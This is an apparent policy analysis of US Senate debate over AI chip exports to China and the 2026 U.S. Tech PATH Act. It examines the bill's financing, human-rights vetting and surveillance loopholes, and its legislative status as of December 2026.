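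On December 2, 2025, the subcommittee on East Asia and international cybersecurity held a hearing on China's challenge to American leadership in AI. The witnesses were Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank; James Mulvenon of Pamir Consulting, a firm that studies Chinese technology; and Tarun Chhabra of the AI company Anthropic. Anthropic had publicly called for tighter chip controls and had a commercial interest in the subject because it competes with Chinese AI developers.

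Two days later Pete Ricketts, the subcommittee's Republican chairman, and Chris Coons, its senior Democrat, introduced the SAFE Chips Act. The bill would stop the Commerce Department for 30 months from loosening the limits on AI chip sales to China. On December 8, Trump announced that Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, could sell its H200 to approved Chinese customers.

In 2020 the committee's Democrats were worried about what Chinese companies sold to foreign police. By the end of 2025, senators from both parties on the committee were more concerned with what American companies sold to China, a subject that belongs mainly to the Banking Committee. The two concerns overlap because Chinese surveillance and AI companies need chips. Two hearings on different subjects cannot establish this shift by themselves, but it also appears in the bills and reports from around the same time.

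### What the Democratic reports found abroad

The July 2025 report by the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's Democrats is mostly about aid and diplomacy, with technology as one of many fields in which China could gain. They write that Chinese financing of digital infrastructure and mining is meant to make other countries dependent on China for the long term. They put the total for nearly 18,000 Chinese development projects between 2000 and 2021 at about $1.5 trillion. That figure includes roads, power plants and much else, so it is a poor measure of digital exports.

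The Democrats are more specific about the International Telecommunication Union (ITU). Under its former secretary-general, who was Chinese, the agency approved dozens of Chinese-backed standards, which developing countries then adopted. An American, Doreen Bogdan-Martin, has led it since 2023, but in June 2025 its council chose Shanghai to host the 2027 World Radio Conference, where governments will negotiate rules for satellites and mobile networks. The Democrats link such defeats to American withdrawal, though they do not show that withdrawal decided the Shanghai vote. They report that the administration canceled the loan of American officials to the ITU and did not go ahead with junior posts there, while China offered to increase the number of its own junior posts at agencies facing American cuts.

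The March 2026 report by the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's Democrats says Trump's decision to allow H200 sales to China gives Beijing chips reportedly up to 13 times as powerful as those it could get before. It adds that the Republican-led House committee on China accused Nvidia of giving "extensive technical support" to Chinese AI companies whose models the Chinese military later used. The report also says the administration banned the H200 in April 2025 and later gave in to industry, but the chip it restricted that month was the H20, a weaker model that Nvidia had designed to comply with the export rules. The H200 was already off limits to China. The mistake understates the Democrats' case, since the administration ended up allowing a much stronger chip than the one it had first restricted.

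The staff examined documents on an agreement that could send hundreds of thousands of advanced chips a year to the United Arab Emirates. They fear the technology could leak to China, because the Emirati company G42 has a long relationship with Huawei. G42 says it has divested from Chinese technology. The White House has not described any specific safeguards. But later in the report, the Democrats credit the Gulf deals with giving the United States leverage and an advantage in AI. Both views may be correct, but the Democrats never weigh the risk of a leak against these benefits.

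Huawei built about half of Africa's 3G networks and 70 percent of its 4G networks, according to a 2021 article, so the figures show how strong the company already was before the cuts. The main digital example from Latin America dates from 2019, when Chinese efforts to win over Brazilian legislators supposedly helped Huawei get into the country's 5G networks. Chinese officials are now courting politicians elsewhere in the region in much the same way. They reportedly aim to invite more than 300 guests a year, including Colombians on fully paid trips. In Europe, the main loss is diplomatic, because American and European officials have stopped using the council they set up in 2021 to coordinate technology and export policy toward China.

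These examples support the claim that the United States has fewer ways to compete, but they provide little evidence that China has sold more surveillance technology as a result. The staff do not name a government that bought a Chinese camera system after losing American help, and they mention surveillance only in passing, when describing Huawei. It may also be too early to tell, since a city surveillance system takes years to negotiate and build.

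### The Republican and administration reply

Republicans on the committee generally agree that China is the main long-term threat. Risch said in January 2025 that American diplomatic tools and laws had not kept up with the threat, and criticized the Biden administration for renewing a science agreement with Beijing. He expected Rubio to turn the State Department into the government's "expert agency on fighting foreign influence." On this view, the old aid system did not defend effectively against China, so shrinking it was not a retreat.

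Rubio has called the former State Department bloated and said USAID had achieved little since the end of the Cold War. The reorganization was supposed to give more responsibility to the regional bureaus, which know the countries best. The argument is partly persuasive on digital policy, because years of American grants did not produce an offer that could match a Chinese loan. But the regional bureaus did not get the staff to take over the work. The office that coordinated aid for the whole Western Hemisphere had five people at the time.

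Trump argued that chip sales to China would support American jobs and manufacturing, and that Biden's rules had forced companies to spend billions on "degraded" products nobody wanted. Nvidia's newest chips remained off limits, and the US government would take 25 percent of the sales. Administration officials also argue that countries without access to American chips will turn to Huawei. That argument is stronger for sales to the Gulf or Southeast Asia than to China, whose government wants domestic suppliers to replace Nvidia anyway. Not all Republicans accept it, as Ricketts's bill and the House committee's complaint show.

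The parties are closest on sales to friendly countries. The Democrats' March report recommends a ban on selling the most advanced AI chips to adversaries and a law to make American technology easier for trusted partners to buy. The administration presented its Gulf deals as a way to have the world's AI infrastructure run on American technology. The parties still disagree about the conditions of such sales and about whether the State Department still has enough staff to arrange them.

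## The 2026 bill to help partner governments buy American technology

Shaheen and Ricketts introduced a bill on May 19, 2026 to make it easier for other governments to buy American technology. The U.S. Senate's *U.S. Technology Procurement and Access to Trusted Hardware Act* (2026), or U.S. Tech PATH Act, would create a State Department program to help these governments choose, finance and run digital systems from American and allied companies. It has not become law, and this Congress has only a few weeks left to pass it.

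The bill's sponsors want the United States to help foreign governments buy digital technology in a similar way to how it has long helped them buy weapons, with planning, financing, training and maintenance, according to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's press release *Ranking Member Shaheen, Senator Ricketts Introduce Bipartisan Legislation*. Shaheen said of the competition with China that "we can offer a better deal." Ricketts stressed exports of the whole American AI "tech stack," from chips and data centers to models and applications.

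### How the program would work

A foreign government would start the process by telling the State Department what it needs. American embassies would look for candidates, and the department would give priority to countries where Chinese technology poses the greatest risk. International organizations could take part too.

The department would then study what the government needs, whether its staff can run the system and whether it can afford the upkeep. Such a study might have shown the Brazilian towns that they could not pay the running costs they signed up for. The department would also help find financing, working with agencies such as the DFC and the US Trade and Development Agency, which pays for project planning abroad. It would try to get the partner to share the cost, though the bill sets no minimum share. It would have to notify four congressional committees 15 days before committing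 money from the CDT Fund, which would finance the program.

The list of products includes cloud services, processors, routers, industrial control software, firewalls, undersea cables, Open RAN equipment and gene sequencers. For AI, it covers computing power, storage, memory, applications, model licenses, closed models, and open models that customers can run on their own machines. Cameras and face recognition are not on the list. But the State Department would review it every year and could add products in which China is gaining a large market share, and Chinese companies already dominate camera sales.

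Everything on the list must meet the bill's definition of trusted cyber and digital technologies. The supplier must be free of ownership, control or influence by a "country of concern" (China, Russia, Iran or North Korea), and the product must not pose an unacceptable risk to American security. The supplier does not have to be American, so Ericsson, Nokia and Samsung could take part. The "American-made" infrastructure fund proposed in 2020 would have excluded them. "Influence" is vague, and many Western technology companies manufacture in China or earn much of their income there. The State and Commerce Departments would have to decide how much of either is too much.

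The bill authorizes $500 million for fiscal years 2026 to 2031, an average of about $83 million a year. It authorizes another $2 million over three years for the office in charge. Fiscal year 2026 has already ended. The program would end eight years after the bill became law.

### What changed in committee

Before the committee voted, Shaheen and Ricketts rewrote the bill in the U.S. Senate's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute*. The program stayed much the same, but several of the changes affect how well it could work.

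| | Introduced version | Reported version |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Once, before the State Department approves a partnership | Repeated every year, with each assessment sent to Congress |
| Hiring | Up to 10 people outside the normal hiring and pay rules, for two years | No special hiring powers |
| Agencies named as partners | Commerce, Homeland Security, Export-Import Bank, DFC, Trade and Development Agency | Commerce, DFC, Trade and Development Agency |
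| Products | Five groups, from software to AI | Adds fiber broadband, and cybersecurity training and consulting |
| Source of the money | CDT Fund | CDT Fund, drawing only on State Department money |

Losing the special hiring powers could hurt the program most. The bill puts the cyber bureau in charge, and the State Department dismissed many of its technology experts in 2025. The reported version calls for more expertise than before, including experience in selling, installing or buying technology, but removes the quickest way to hire people who have it. It also orders a study of a technology career track for diplomats, which could take a year and would not staff the office in the meantime.

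The Export-Import Bank of the United States lends to foreign buyers of American goods, so it is the closest American equivalent to China Exim Bank. The State Department could still work with the bank despite its removal from the list of agencies, because the list only gives examples. The committee did not discuss the change in public. The bank may have been removed because the Banking Committee oversees export financing and might have claimed a say over a bill that named the bank.

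The new section on funding could matter more, because all the money would have to come from what Congress gives the State Department. Unless the Appropriations Committee raised the department's total, the program would take money from other diplomacy or aid.

The protections for market competition did not change. The bill as introduced in the Senate already barred the State Department from replacing competition among American companies or making its help depend on business terms that a company would not freely accept. Foreign governments could also keep buying American technology outside the program without U.S. government approval. The department could give small American companies extra help, as long as it did not give them an unfair advantage.

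### Safeguards against American-backed repression

The bill's definition of "trusted" technology concerns the supplier's ties and the security of the United States and Americans, but does not protect the buyer's own citizens. An American face recognition system could meet the definition and still help a government follow dissidents.

The bill would also require the State Department to vet each partner government. Section 4(i)(2)(A) covers the government's general record of serious human rights abuses, corruption or bans under the Leahy law, which stops American aid to foreign security units that commit gross abuses. Section 4(i)(2)(B) covers misuse of technology, including unlawful surveillance, monitoring of journalists and opposition parties, internet shutdowns and political censorship.

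The bill automatically disqualifies a government only for misusing technology. A government whose soldiers torture prisoners could therefore stay eligible unless the Secretary of State also found that it had misused technology, although other laws might still block the aid.

Even the rule on technology has a gap, because it refers to technology "supported by this Act," which a new partner would not have yet. The vetting clause covers governments "likely" to misuse the technology, but the disqualification clause applies to those that "engage in" the misuse. If the Secretary took those words literally, the rule would exclude no government at the start. Under a broader reading, the department could treat a government's abuse of its Chinese cameras as a sign that it might misuse American ones. Congress could clarify which reading it intends by adding a few words.

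The yearly risk assessments are mainly about China. They must cover "misuse and diversion," but the factors the bill names are the partner's enforcement of export controls, its history of passing technology to countries of concern, and those countries' investments in its important industries. The annual report to Congress must list suppliers, purchases and the risk of technology leaks, but it does not have to include the human rights vetting. All agreements would provide for end-use monitoring, meaning checks on who uses the equipment and for what. These checks could catch abuse, but the bill lets the State Department decide how and how often to do them.

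The bill's clearest protection is a limit on who can get money. Civilian agencies qualify, but police and military agencies qualify only if they own and operate the country's civilian critical infrastructure, a term the bill does not define.

### A city that wants police cameras

Suppose a port city of two million people wants 3,000 police cameras with face recognition, a data center and a command center. Huawei has offered the whole system with a Chinese state loan, and the mayor asks the American embassy for an alternative. The national government would probably have to make the request, because the bill deals with "foreign government" partners and does not mention cities. If the country passed the vetting, the State Department could support some parts of the project.

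| Part of the project | Buyer | Could the program pay? |
|---|---|---|
| Study of needs and running costs | Transport department | Yes |
| Fiber network and cybersecurity | Digital ministry | Yes |
| Data center and cloud storage | Digital ministry | Yes |
| AI software for timing traffic lights | Transport department | Yes, as an AI application |
| Traffic cameras | Transport department | Unclear, since cameras are not on the list |
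| Police cameras, face recognition and command center | Police | No, unless the police own and operate civilian critical infrastructure |

The police would therefore get none of the equipment they asked for, and Huawei's bid would still be the only one covering the whole project. The city could buy the network and data center through the American program and the cameras from Huawei, or buy everything from Huawei because that is simpler.

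It would also be hard to keep civilian and police use separate. A fiber network built for traffic lights can carry police video, and a transport department can give officers access to its cameras. The bill does not forbid this, so the State Department would have to write limits into the agreement and then check that the city kept to them.

The exception for critical infrastructure could be a bigger loophole. A government could argue that its police qualify if they also own and run the emergency telephone network. The limit depends on what the agency owns, and the text does not clearly require the agency to spend the money on that infrastructure. It is unclear whether the exception would cover a combined emergency and surveillance system like Ecuador's.

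The bill would fill only part of the gap in what Washington can offer. It could help American and allied companies compete to supply the networks, cloud services and AI software around a safe city system, but mostly not the police system itself. This is a reasonable choice, because matching the full Chinese package would mean subsidizing the kind of surveillance that alarmed the committee's Democratic staff in 2020.

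### The administration's own programs

The administration already has two related efforts, one of which is the American AI Exports Program, which Trump ordered in July 2025 and the Commerce Department runs. Groups of companies propose complete packages of chips, data center equipment, cloud services, models, security and applications for particular foreign markets. The government then chooses some packages for diplomatic support and priority access to federal loans, guarantees and other financing. The department's first public step, in October 2025, was to ask companies how the packages should work.

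The Tech PATH program would thus start from what a foreign government wants to buy, rather than from what American companies want to sell, as the Exports Program does. The two could work together. For example, a ministry might use the State Department's help to work out its needs and then choose a package that Commerce had approved. They could also duplicate each other, since both deal with AI, financing and many of the same countries. The bill requires the new office to coordinate with other federal efforts to promote American technology, but puts neither department in charge of the other.

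Pax Silica, a supply initiative the State Department announced on December 11, 2025, aims to secure the materials, factories and infrastructure needed for AI and semiconductors through agreements with partner countries and companies. Japan, South Korea, Britain and Australia were among the first to join, and Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and India followed in early 2026. These early results are diplomatic. Most of these countries can contribute money, minerals or manufacturing, while a government that needs an affordable data center has less to contribute and less to gain. Under the bill, the Tech PATH program "may support" Pax Silica, so the State Department could also steer the money to these richer partners instead of the countries that buy Chinese systems for their low price.

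### How the money compares

China's Belt and Road activity reportedly came to $213 billion in 2025, about 2,500 times the bill's yearly average. The comparison is of little use because the Chinese total covers far more than technology and includes construction work that the host countries pay for.

China's $200 million offer to Ghana for a single project is more than twice what the Tech PATH Act would authorize worldwide in an average year. The bill's yearly average is also slightly below the $100 million that the committee wanted for digital connectivity in 2021.

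But Ghana would have to repay a loan, while much of the American money could be grants. The bill also calls for "blended finance," in which public money covers some of the risk or cost so that private investors will lend the rest. If each public dollar attracted five private ones, for example, $83 million could bring in about $415 million in private money a year, enough for two projects the size of Ghana's. That ratio would be hard to reach in countries that private lenders consider risky.

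Larger sums would have to come from the DFC. In December 2025 Congress raised the limit on the DFC's total commitments to $205 billion, but that limit covers many years of projects in every sector, and the Tech PATH Act does not reserve any of it for technology. The State Department would mainly contribute by preparing projects well enough for the DFC or a private bank to finance them.

### Objections on cost, dependence and demand

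Some taxpayers will ask why the State Department should help rich technology companies find customers, especially if the money comes out of other foreign aid. The sum is small by federal standards, and partners are supposed to share the cost. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, would also review the program within a year and at least every two years after that. These are good protections against an expensive failure, but they are less reassuring to someone who would rather spend the money on vaccines or anti-censorship tools.

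Foreign buyers worry that they would exchange dependence on China for dependence on the United States. The program aims partly to build "pipelines" of purchases from American companies that would continue after it ends. Washington could also use export controls to cut off advanced technology later. The bill offers some protection by letting partners use allied suppliers, Open RAN equipment and open AI models, and buy outside the program. A government that ran an open model on its own servers would be harder to cut off than one that rented everything from an American cloud provider, though it would still need replacement chips.

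Demand is the hardest of these problems to judge in advance. The bill's findings assert "strong demand" for trusted American technology, and Ricketts called the demand "clear," but neither the bill nor the press release gives figures. The findings also acknowledge that governments increasingly turn to China for low prices, adequate performance, training and maintenance. The version the committee reported adds "ease and speed of acquisition" to these reasons, which fits what buyers told Chilukuri and Scanlon.

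There is some demand for American products, since American companies made nearly as many surveillance AI deals as Chinese ones in the data of Beraja and colleagues. It is less clear how many poorer governments would choose American products at a price they can afford. Cost-sharing would help to show this, because a government that pays part of the price is more likely to want the product. The annual reports would also show what each partner bought. If few governments signed up even with help, that would suggest price is a bigger obstacle than red tape.

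### Where the bill stands in December 2026

The Senate Foreign Relations Committee approved the bill on June 17, 2026, in a single voice vote on 22 bills. Nobody discussed it, and no senator voted against it aloud, although members could register a "no" in writing afterward. The vote shows that the bill had no determined opponents on the committee, but it is little evidence of how much support the bill has. At the same meeting, Shaheen said that the committee had passed 50 bills since the previous year and that she wished some of them would reach the Senate floor.

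Risch reported the bill on July 27, according to the U.S. Senate's publication record, and it has been waiting for a vote by the full Senate since. It does not appear to have a companion bill in the House. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Readout* (2026) of its December 1 meeting lists only nominations and promotions. The committee voted 12–9 to approve one of the nominees, Sarah Rogers, to lead the US Agency for Global Media, which had withheld the Open Technology Fund's money.

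This Congress ends on January 3, 2027. If the bill doesn't pass before then, alone or as part of a larger measure such as the annual defense act, it will expire and a senator will have to reintroduce it.

Shaheen will not be there to do it, because she did not run for reelection. Democrats won the Senate in November, and Chris Coons is set to become the committee's chairman, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Midterm Elections Augur Oversight Shift* (2026). Gregory Meeks, a New York Democrat, will lead the House Foreign Affairs Committee. The Senate still has to make Coons's selection official. The majority party picks committee chairs through its own rules and votes, but seniority usually counts most, as the law firm Jenner & Block's *Democrats Flip the Senate* explains.

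Coons could plausibly champion a new version. He worked with Ricketts on the SAFE Chips Act, and at the June meeting he said many of the 22 bills deserved to become law, though he did not single out this one. He also sits on the Appropriations Committee, which would have to provide the money. Trump would still need to sign the bill. It fits his administration's goal of selling American AI abroad, but it would also rebuild some of the technology staff that his State Department cut.
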